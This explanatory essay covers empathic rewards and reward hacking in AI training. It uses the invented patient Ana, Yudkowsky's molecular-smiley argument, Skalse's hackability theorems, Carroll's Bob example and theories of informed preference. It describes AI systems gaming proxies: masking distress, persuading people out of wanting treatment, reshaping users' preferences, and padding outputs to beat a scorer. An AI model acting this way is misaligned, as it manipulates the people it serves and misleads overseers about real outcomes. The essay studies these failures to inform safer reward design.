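# Rewarding AI for idealized or informed preferences instead of visible distress

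## Empathic reward and why its anchor matters

An empathic reward is a training signal for an AI system that rises when another being seems to fare better and falls when it seems to suffer. The idea dates back at least to 2001, and since 2025 several research groups have trained chatbots on signals of this kind. Because the reward depends on how the being appears, a system can earn it by relieving suffering or by hiding the distress, and hiding may be easier. One family of remedies keeps the reward but bases it on something other than the person's present state. This could be what they would want if they were informed, what they would approve on reflection, what they would say afterwards, or how they fare compared with what would otherwise have happened. It is an open question whether any of these removes the incentive to game the signal or just gives the system a different signal to game.

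### Reward, proxy and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make high-reward actions more likely. The system gets no explanation of what the designer intended. This hardly matters in chess, where the designer wants the program to win and can give it 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. But nobody knows how to directly score whether a person is all right, so the designer has to settle for a proxy, which is something measurable such as a rating, a facial expression or another model's output. The anchor is what the designer wants the proxy to track.

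*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) includes test cases in which the proxy reward is a score from 0 to 10 for how far a chatbot's reply agrees with the user's belief. The "true" reward measures whether the reply offers a more realistic explanation of the user's experiences, mentions missing evidence, shows empathy and teaches relevant facts. A reply that flatters a mistaken user scores well on the proxy and badly on most of these other criteria. The researchers add that their true reward is itself a proxy for what they care about, and that they would not expect good results from maximizing it in practice.

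Reward hacking happens when a system exploits a flaw in the reward and scores well while behaving in a way the designer did not want. It requires no intent on the system's part, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that learned to name the emotions it recognized. The scoring rule ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty, and each one raised the chance of matching the right answer. The model produced long strings of emotion words until the researchers added a penalty for length.

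Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. Usually, people pick the better of two replies, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the chatbot is trained to raise the predicted score. Its reward is therefore a prediction of someone's opinion of a reply, which is different from whether the reply helped anyone. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, used a related method for emotional support. They took real conversations with people seeking support, had several language models write the next reply, and showed the replies in pairs to annotators, collecting three judgments per pair and taking the majority vote. The resulting 2,800 pairs helped train a model that writes a new scoring sheet for each turn of a conversation, since a person may want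 comfort first and practical help later. However, the annotators were only reading the conversations, so they had to guess what helped the person seeking support.

### Empathic reward does not need felt empathy

The definition of an empathic reward describes the signal and leaves open whether the system receiving it feels anything, so a counter attached to a smile detector would qualify. A person who winces at a friend's injury presumably feels something too, but the AI proposals do not depend on the AI having feelings.

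Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward signals as a possible model for AI, described the idea in 2025 under the name "sympathy reward". He hypothesizes that circuits in the human hypothalamus and brainstem produce positive reward when a friend or an admired person seems to feel pleasure, and negative reward when they seem to feel displeasure. Just thinking about the friend can trigger the reward. The obvious result is that people help each other.

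Byrnes also concludes that, because the signal follows how the friend *seems* to be doing, a person can get relief by looking away, by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or by finding a reason to believe the sufferer is fine. The same signal gives people some incentive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink without asking. Most people don't do this, which Byrnes attributes to a separate drive, the pleasure of other people's approval. An AI trained on an empathic reward alone would have the same incentive without the drive for approval to restrain it.

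Such training already exists. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small language model to comfort a simulated user, which was itself a language model with a persona, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply the simulated user updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. When the conversation ended, the reward was the last score divided by 100:

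$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

where $e_T$ is the emotion score after the final turn. The model's result on a benchmark of supportive conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended with the user at rock bottom (a score below 10) fell from 76% to 9%.

That is a large effect, but the benchmark used the same kind of simulated user as the training, played by default by the same language model, so the result mostly shows that the system learned to raise this score. Huang and colleagues later compared models trained this way with the untrained original, using three newer language models as judges. On the benchmark that resembles the training, the trained model led by more than 30 points under every judge. On EQBench3, a role-play test of emotional intelligence, it stayed within two points of the original. On EMPA, which scores how well a reply's empathy fits the particular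 person, it gained about eleven points under one judge and lost a little under the other two. This evidence is limited, because Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and the three tests measure somewhat different skills. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if the training had improved the proxy much more than what it was meant to measure.

### Hibbard's proposal and the manufactured smile

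The dispute about such rewards long predates chatbots. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines an emotion, love for all humans, instead of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought any set of laws would be ambiguous, and worried about a super-intelligent lawyer hunting for loopholes. In his plan, relatively simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values, with positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative when they are not. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and things like health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values too.

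The column is more careful than its later reputation suggests. Hibbard warned against reducing the values to one number, such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. His model was a mother who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. But the design relies on a recognizer of expressions, whose output is a proxy for the anchor, happiness.

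Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the column as an example of technical failure in a book chapter he circulated in 2006. He argued that if a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones also counted a tiny picture of a smiley as a smile, a powerful enough AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that this is contradictory, because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

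Yudkowsky (2006), in an email to Hibbard, answered that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way a human would. A system can register every difference between a drawing and a face and still classify both as "happy". *Magical Categories*, an essay by Yudkowsky, supports this with a calculation. A black-and-white image with 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways of dividing them into smiles and everything else. For any real set of labelled photographs, many of these divisions fit every label but disagree about molecular smileys. This disagreement will not show up early, because a weak AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody gets to label one "not a smile".

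Hibbard (2006) reasonably replied, in a further email, that people agree very widely on what counts as a human, and argued that an AI rewarded for matching that consensus would learn to match it. By then he had given up hard-wiring in favour of recognition that keeps learning. The counting argument shows that nothing guarantees the right division, but a given learning method could still find it, and people manage to learn the concept from few examples.

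Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, also took Hibbard's side. Loosemore argued that a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning is fallible, and so would reconsider when its programmers protested that they had never intended smileys. That would help if the machine's goals gave weight to what the programmers intended. A reward for recognized happiness gives their intent no weight, so a protest would count only as some unhappy faces.

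The smileys are the weaker half of Yudkowsky's argument. In the same essay, Yudkowsky then grants Hibbard a perfect recognizer, one that accepts every expression Hibbard would call a smile and rejects all others. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, it can wire their faces into a permanent smile. The recognizer correctly identifies these as human smiles, but they no longer reflect how anyone feels. Neither human consensus about what a smile looks like nor a better camera would prevent this.

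Hibbard (2012) later conceded, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, that an AI built to give people long-term life satisfaction would maximize its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He considered the smiley argument moot after that. This objection goes further than the one about wired-up faces, because the modified people might be sincerely satisfied.

Something close to the 2001 scheme now runs on a small scale. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) trains a dialogue system with a reward of +1 when a simulated user's next emotion is positive, 0 when it is neutral and -1 when it is negative. Such a system can only send text to a simulator, so it can't alter anyone's face to earn reward. The same kind of reward is more worrying in a system that can do more.

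### Ana's pain

A small example with invented numbers lets us compare rewards by arithmetic. Ana has a painful but treatable condition, and the AI that looks after her has four options. It can TREAT the condition, though treatment is unpleasant at first. It can MASK it with a drug that reduces the pain she shows on her face more than the pain she feels. It can RECONCILE her to it by persuading her that the pain is normal and not worth treating, or it can WAIT and do nothing.

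| Action | Shown distress this week | Suffering over the year |
|---|---|---|
| TREAT | 7 | 20 |
| MASK | 1 | 60 |
| RECONCILE | 3 | 80 |
| WAIT | 6 | 90 |

Both columns are in points, and lower is better. Shown distress is what a camera and a microphone would pick up. Suffering is what Ana experiences, which no instrument can measure directly.

Suppose the reward is minus the distress Ana shows. TREAT, the best action for her, then gets the lowest reward at -7, while WAIT gets -6, RECONCILE -3 and MASK -1. The AI therefore picks MASK, and Ana suffers 60 points over the year when she could have suffered 20. If the drug and the persuasion were both unavailable, the AI would pick WAIT and leave her in pain.

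Rewarding improvement instead of the level does not fix this for Ana. *MICA* (2026) rewards improvement in a simulated user, giving a positive reward when a reply brings the user closer to having their emotional needs met. This serves a good purpose, which is to stop a poor reply from earning credit because the user was already in a good state. But if Ana shows 6 points of distress now, the improvements are -1 for TREAT, 5 for MASK, 3 for RECONCILE and 0 for WAIT. Subtracting the same starting point from every option does not change their order.

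Asking Ana what she wants is the other obvious fix, but RECONCILE undermines it. Once the AI has talked her out of wanting treatment, she will sincerely say she doesn't want it. Self-reports can mislead even when nobody has tried to change the person's mind. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on training empathetic chatbots, found that the support people say they prefer often differs from what they need in the moment, so a reward model based on their stated preferences learns to reward the wrong replies.

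Some proposals therefore anchor the reward in something other than Ana's face or her present opinion. The reward could follow her informed preference, which is what she would want if she knew and vividly understood the relevant facts about her condition and the four options. It could follow her endorsement on reflection, which is what she would approve after a specified process of thinking it over, or her hindsight verdict, which she gives after living through the consequences of the AI's action or being shown them. It could also follow the verdict of her earlier self, or of her uninfluenced self, the person she would have been had the AI not acted on her. Finally, it could follow her counterfactual wellbeing, which is how well she fares compared with how she would have fared under a stated alternative, such as the AI doing nothing.

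## How to tell whether a new anchor only moves the problem

An AI rewarded for satisfying Ana's informed preferences may still be able to game the reward, because those preferences can't be observed directly and the reward needs a proxy for them. Informed preference does look like a safer anchor than shown distress, since a drug that relaxes Ana's face doesn't change what she would want if she understood her condition. Both points also apply to the other anchors, such as her considered approval and the verdict of her uninfluenced self.

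### An argument in four premises

The worry comes down to a short argument:

1. Nobody observes the idealized or counterfactual verdict at the time when the AI receives its reward.
2. The reward therefore reads an estimate of that verdict.
3. The estimate has inputs that the AI can affect, or errors that it can find.
4. Strong optimization exploits those inputs and errors.

If all four premises hold, the new anchor has moved the proxy without getting rid of it.

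Suppose the designers train a second model to predict what a well-informed Ana would choose, using her medical notes, her messages and the choices of similar patients. The AI that looks after Ana writes some of the notes, so it can describe her pain as trivial. If the designers stop it from writing notes, the predictor will still make mistakes. It might overrate any option that comes with a confident explanation, and training would then favour confident explanations.

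The best support for the first two premises comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider two ways to find a person's "true reward function", meaning what the person would want an AI to optimize, all things considered. One way is to collect ordinary feedback and correct it for bias. This requires an accurate model of human bias, and they point to earlier proofs that no method can learn such a model in general. The other way is to question the person in an ideal state of mind, but nobody can reach a state of full information and perfect calm, so designers will be working with an estimate. This is a convincing case against perfect access, though a designer may be able to do well with imperfect access.

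The claim that the AI can influence the estimate's inputs is harder to settle in general. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing a 2020 paper on the subject, warns that an AI can have room to manipulate what it learns even under a respectable-looking method that starts with a prior belief about someone's preferences and updates it on evidence. Somebody still has to specify which facts about the world count as evidence about preferences, and an AI that acts in the world can help bring those facts about. The post also describes conditions that designers could impose to prevent this, so the claim holds for many designs but not necessarily all.

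The last premise, that strong optimization exploits whatever flaws there are, is the most open to doubt. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a version of it from five axioms. They show that any optimized agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation does not cover. However, one axiom is that optimization is effective, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute.

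Not every flaw in a proxy is exploitable. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks outcomes correctly, so maximizing it does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as optimization gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the turning point is a "hacking threshold", and a designer who stops before it gets the gains and avoids the decline. But finding the threshold requires an independent measure of the true reward, and there may not be one for something like an informed preference.

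We can sort remedies by which premise of the problem they would make false. If the designer waits for a person's hindsight verdict, the verdict is no longer unobservable, because the person really does give it, only later. If the AI treats a person's reactions as evidence about an unknown reward, the reward no longer has to be the estimate itself. Other designs try to keep the AI away from the estimate's inputs, for example by recording a judgement before the AI acts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes a weaker approach and caps how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline. Finally, a designer can try to stop optimization from finding the flaws, either by limiting the optimization or by making the flaws harder to exploit. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does the latter by training against a set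 of plausible proxies, so that exploiting one of them is not enough.

A remedy that only protects the inputs doesn't fix the predictor's errors, so it answers only half of the third premise. But the argument's conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the new proxy may still be better than the old one. Ana is probably safer if the AI can get its reward only by misleading a panel of doctors than if it can get it by giving her a muscle relaxant.

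### Four failures and four questions

Signal tampering means changing the reward's input without changing the anchor. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recall a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which tricked the reward model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the general pattern, in which an agent gets more reward by interfering with the reward function's input than by doing its task. MASK is mostly a case of this, because it lowers Ana's visible distress from 6 to 1 but leaves her with two thirds of the suffering.

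Judge influence means changing the judge's beliefs or values so that the verdict improves. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists this separately from tampering with inputs and calls influencing the users whose responses train the reward model "feedback tampering". If Ana is the judge, RECONCILE is an example. It is harder to catch than MASK because her new opinion is sincere. Designers can't simply forbid the AI to change her mind, because a good doctor also changes her beliefs and improves her verdict by explaining that the unpleasant part of treatment soon passes.

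*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates hacks that come from a flawed reward from hacks that come from an under-constrained environment, such as a glitch in a game, and notes that the usual fix for a glitch is to repair the environment. Designers can't make that repair when the weak point in the environment is a patient's mind.

Estimation error is a mistake in the proxy that the AI did not cause but that optimization can find and exploit. Wahi describes a working system in which an automatic process repeatedly revised a prompt and a language model judged the results. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed the judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by using words the judge tended to approve. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change. Nobody had influenced the judge, and the search found a bias that was there from the start.

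An anchor is the wrong standard if it differs from what is good for the person, even if the proxy measures it perfectly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a preference model, which predicts which chatbot replies people will favour. The researchers sampled several replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept the one the preference model scored highest, and checked whether it tended to disempower the user, for instance by taking over a value judgement. The preference model sometimes scored such a reply above available alternatives without that tendency. The effect was not strong, and the researchers suggest that people may favour these replies in the short term. If so, the preference model was measuring its anchor correctly, but what people like at the moment is a poor guide to what serves them.

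The four-premise argument is about the gap between a proxy and its anchor, so it does not cover a wrong standard. A designer could defeat every premise and still build a system that faithfully pursues the wrong thing. That is why a test of any design needs four questions, one for each failure:

1. **Signal tampering:** Can the AI change what the reward reads while leaving the anchor as it was?
2. **Judge influence:** Can the AI improve the verdict by changing the judge's beliefs or values?
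3. **Estimation error:** What mistakes does the proxy already contain, and how hard will training search for them?
4. **Wrong standard:** If the proxy measured the anchor perfectly, would the highest-scoring outcome be good for the person?

Changing the anchor can improve the answer to one question but worsen the answer to another. For example, replacing the camera with Ana's own report lowers the reward for MASK but raises it for RECONCILE.

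### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse and colleagues turned the question of whether a proxy is safe into mathematics. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let $J_1$ be the value under the true reward and $J_2$ the value under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ and an environment, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

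$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is unhackable if improving the proxy reward never lowers the true reward, though it may leave the true reward unchanged. Shown distress fails this test because moving from TREAT to WAIT raises the proxy reward from -7 to -6 but also raises Ana's suffering from 20 to 90.

An unhackable proxy doesn't have to include everything that matters. In one example, someone wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cares about the three rooms equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't raise its score in a way that leaves the owner worse off, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

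This is encouraging only if the robot, or the AI, can't also randomize. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions by chance, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. So a useful, unhackable proxy for Ana's suffering would have to rank every possible policy as her suffering does.

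Ana's case shows how randomizing does this. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for TREAT and 0 for anything else is unhackable among the four plain actions, because TREAT has the highest reward and the least suffering, and the other three tie on reward. But suppose the AI can also choose TREAT with probability 0.3 and WAIT with probability 0.7. This lottery has an expected reward of 0.3 and expected suffering of $0.3 \times 20 + 0.7 \times 90 = 69$. Choosing MASK for certain has a reward of 0 and suffering of 60. The lottery gets more reward than MASK even though it causes more suffering, so the pair is hackable when the AI can randomize.

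The general proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If policies are points in a space, each reward is a slope over that space. Unless the two slopes point the same way, some small step raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other, and the set of all stochastic policies always has room for that step. Keeping only the policies that score close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because these sets still have room for small steps in every direction.

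For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one straight line. For instance, if the list contains only TREAT and WAIT, any proxy that scores them differently either matches the true order or reverses it. Some infinite sets in which policies cannot vary in every direction also allow a useful unhackable proxy, but others do not.

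The theorem does not show how bad the hacking would be. The reward of 1 for TREAT is hackable, but an AI that maximized it would give Ana the best option every time. The definition counts any reversed pair of policies, no matter how small the difference or how unlikely training is to move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also observe that, with some care, designers had so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

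Two later works help to separate the serious cases. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers training in which an automatic checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. The share of wrong answers among those it accepts can grow even while the number of correct answers grows. This becomes hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues only once correctness falls while acceptance rises. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that initially correlate with the true reward. Under this definition, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than some reference policy.

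This is closer to what a designer would worry about, but the result depends heavily on the reference. MASK leaves Ana with 60 points of suffering, which is better than the 90 she would have under WAIT but far worse than if an ordinary doctor had treated her.

Some of the new anchors add another source of error because they need a simulation of how things would turn out for Ana, not just a score for how she is. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a parallel result for simulators. If the set of policies allows variation in every direction, an imperfect world model will reverse the order of some pair of policies unless it ranks them all correctly or gives them all the same value. For finite sets of policies, there is no matching guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists.

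The same paper does give a limit on the damage, which depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities are off by at most a tenth of a percentage point. With an effective horizon of 10 steps, the simulator's estimate of each policy's total reward is off by at most about 0.09 points out of a possible 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit is about 9 points out of a possible 100. So a simulator that is safe for judging Ana's week could be quite unsafe for judging her year.

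### When the AI can change the person

All of this assumes that there is one true reward and that it stays put. RECONCILE is awkward for that assumption, because Ana evaluates the same untreated pain differently before and after. Carroll and colleagues built a model for such cases, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. A DR-MDP adds the person's changing point of view:

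$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states of the world, $A$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so the AI's action can change both. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give one step. The same step can get a different score under a different $\theta$.

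The model leaves open which of these scores the AI should maximize. The designers have to choose, and the obvious choice is to score each step from the point of view the person has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

where $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the AI takes into account. A recommender system that learns from clicks does roughly this, since each click reflects what the user is like when clicking. So does an empathic reward that adds up a person's mood from moment to moment.

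The main example is a man called Bob. At each step, the AI can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob rates the content at -100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates the content at 100 and being left alone at -100.

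If the AI always shows the content, it gets -100 in the first step and 100 in every later step, because Bob has changed by then. Over $H$ steps this totals $-100 + 100(H-1)$, compared with $10H$ for leaving him alone. With two steps, changing Bob yields 0 and leaving him alone yields 20, so the AI leaves him alone. With three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and the gap grows by 90 with every further step. An AI that maximizes real-time reward will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever the horizon is longer than two steps, only because its reward goes up when he is easier to please.

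The example does not depend on unusual numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and a permanent change. If the person's average score after the change can exceed the best average available without it by some fixed margin, however small, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to change the person.

One could object that if Bob's scores are right, changing him must be correct, because he ends up with more of what he values. Carroll and colleagues reply that this relies on two contested assumptions: that one can add up a person's good and bad moments over time, and that a point from Bob before the change is worth the same as a point from Bob after it.

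A different objection is that -100 is too small, and that natural Bob's score should have reflected how long he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. Over 100 steps, it would have to be below -8,900 to protect him. But if natural Bob may make his scores more extreme to get the result he wants, so may changed Bob, and the scores could escalate without end. This seems a fair reply, though it also means that the scores in a DR-MDP don't show how much weight each version of Bob deserves.

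The disagreement between the two versions shows up when each of them scores the same three steps from start to finish:

| What the AI does for three steps | Natural Bob's total | Changed Bob's total | Real-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves Bob alone | 30 | -300 | 30 |
| Shows conspiracy content | -300 | 300 | 100 |

Natural Bob would want the AI never to show him the content, even if he had somehow become a conspiracy theorist, while changed Bob would want the AI always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous, meaning no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. When all versions of the person agree on the best policy, the designers can just pick it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which version's scores count. The options include Bob's final state, his initial state, the states he would have passed through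 without the AI, and whichever state the designers trust most. Another option is to require that every version of him be at least as well off as if the AI did nothing.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same states, actions and numbers as Bob's, but here many people would side with the changed person instead of the natural one. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. Tired Diana rates a nudge -100 and being left alone 10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone -100, and she would want the nudges even for times when she is tired.

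A formula that uses only those numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so if the right answers differ, it will get one of them wrong. One could reply that the designers should add what the model leaves out, such as whether the person came to the new view through exercise or through propaganda. Carroll and colleagues accept that this would help in principle, but doubt that anyone could list everything relevant for a system that deals with people's hobbies, politics and health at once.

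## What people would want if they were informed

People often want things that turn out badly for them because they are wrong about some fact. Several philosophers have therefore based theories of a person's good on informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if they understood the relevant facts. The hard parts are describing the informed person and finding out what that person would want.

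### From informed desires to an informed adviser

On the simplest desire theory, something is good for a person if they desire it. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the counterexample of someone who wants a very strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. The natural fix is to count only the desires the person would have if they knew the facts.

The moral philosopher Richard Brandt developed a version of this idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). For Brandt, a desire is rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Despite the name, no therapist judges the desires, because Brandt wanted the test to rely only on facts and logic. A smoker might picture a diseased lung at every craving, and if the craving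 would fade after enough repetitions, it is irrational.

Brandt stressed that a desire fails only to the extent that the repetition "would actually diminish it". *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this is no real restriction, since "would" still refers to an exercise that may never take place. An AI designer has the same problem, because unless Ana actually goes through the process, someone has to guess how it would end.

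Knowing the facts may also not be enough. Shemmer lists further conditions that a full-information theory could add: the person should know about every life open to them, be clever enough to understand what they learn, have experienced those lives, and be instrumentally rational, meaning they choose effective means to their ends. Each condition addresses a weakness in the theory but makes the informed person less like the actual one. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer has an informed self who has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self would love to spend the afternoon on a difficult problem, but that is very little evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

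Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) avoids this by making the informed self an adviser. The adviser, A+, is an actual person, A, given full factual knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless instrumental rationality. Regardless of what A+ wants for themselves, something is good for A if A+ would want A to want or seek it, supposing A+ were to end up in A's actual position.

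*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that the change is meant to avoid what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. The fallacy is to define a thing by what would happen under some condition when meeting that condition would change the thing. Information is the clearest example. A+ already knows everything, so A+ doesn't want to learn more. If A's good were whatever A+ wanted for A+, learning would not be good for A, however little A knew. But as an adviser, A+ can still want A to learn.

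Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't detect in themselves, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead, even though he knows how unappealing Lonnie finds them.

Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear liquids good for him. The adviser's wish results from those facts and doesn't itself make the liquids good. This may be useful to a designer, who could measure dehydration instead of imagining an adviser. That works for Lonnie because everyone agrees that he wants to feel better. Where people disagree about which facts matter, the designer still needs the adviser to settle it.

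The adviser also has to be on the person's side, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. Shemmer imagines an informed self who wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self. He can be fully informed and good at achieving his own ends and still have this perverse wish. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means trying to promote someone's wellbeing, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

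Shemmer responds by requiring that the adviser could in principle justify the advice to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust. Suppose an informed self converts to a religion, and the facts permit the conversion but don't require it. He would then want his actual self to convert too, but he couldn't show that this was reasonable from the actual self's point of view, so the advice doesn't count. Shemmer thinks this is the only coherent reading of Railton's theory, but argues that it no longer matches what we ordinarily mean by wellbeing. It would still be a sensible requirement for an AI that claims to know what Ana would want, since it rules out any recommendation that her doctor or her sister couldn't check.

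### Whether anyone could be fully informed

The best-known objection comes from David Sobel and Connie Rosati, writing separately in the mid-1990s. To choose between possible lives, the adviser has to know what each one is like for the person living it. But some experiences depend on not having had others. Life in a secluded religious community may feel as it does partly because the members have never known anything else, and someone who remembers twenty years as a nightclub owner can't have that experience. Comparing the two lives seems to require having both points of view at once, but having one rules out having the other.

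The adviser could live each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next. But the adviser would need all the memories back to compare the lives, and it is unclear what sort of person would then be making the comparison, or why that person's taste should decide the result. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the full-information approach is "unworkable". Shemmer accepts the argument against the theory as usually stated, but thinks it does not defeat his own reading of the theory.

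Rosati's second objection, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her paper, starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose someone tells Ana that her fully informed self would want her to give up painting. Ana could reply that this self isn't really her, because becoming fully informed might have changed her character a great deal, perhaps giving her traits she now finds repugnant.

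Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's premise that something can be good for a person only if she is able to care about it, and argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. If the premise is false, Ana's indifference to her informed self's advice doesn't prove that the advice is wrong. Beaulieu (1997) stays closer to Rosati and proposes counting a person's ideals, including ideals about what sort of person to be, among the motives that the informed self starts with. If Ana hopes never to become cynical, her informed self's verdict would then reflect that hope. Rosati herself allows that the informed viewpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person seek it.

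This concession gives a designer most of what they need for Ana's medical decision. She wants to know whether the pain is treatable, how unpleasant the treatment is and how long the unpleasant part lasts. She would clearly still be Ana once she had those answers. She also doesn't have to compare whole lives, because she has only four options and they concern one year. I therefore think Sobel and Rosati's objections do limited damage in cases like hers, but they apply fully to a general-purpose assistant that advises people on careers, religion and whom to marry.

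Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes a related weakness that arises when the question is about ends. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable abroad, and there is a music festival near his apartment. If he already loves music, it is easy to say that his informed self would want him to go, but that answer comes from his present tastes. If he would come to love music only after becoming fully informed, it is unclear why that should matter to him now, when he feels nothing on hearing it. And if no outsider can tell what informed David would want, the theory seems to rely on David's own unexplained wishes. Lonnie's case is easier because he and his adviser both want him to feel better and disagree only about the means.

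The most important objection for AI comes from J. David Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). The same facts can be presented as statistics, a film, a diagram or a patient's story. Each may be vivid in its own way and people may respond differently to each, so asking for an "ideally vivid" presentation does not settle which to use. There may be no single thing that Ana would want if she knew the facts, only what she would want after learning them in a particular way. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), by Don Loeb, also criticized these theories, and David Enoch later challenged the reasons for idealizing people's desires at all.

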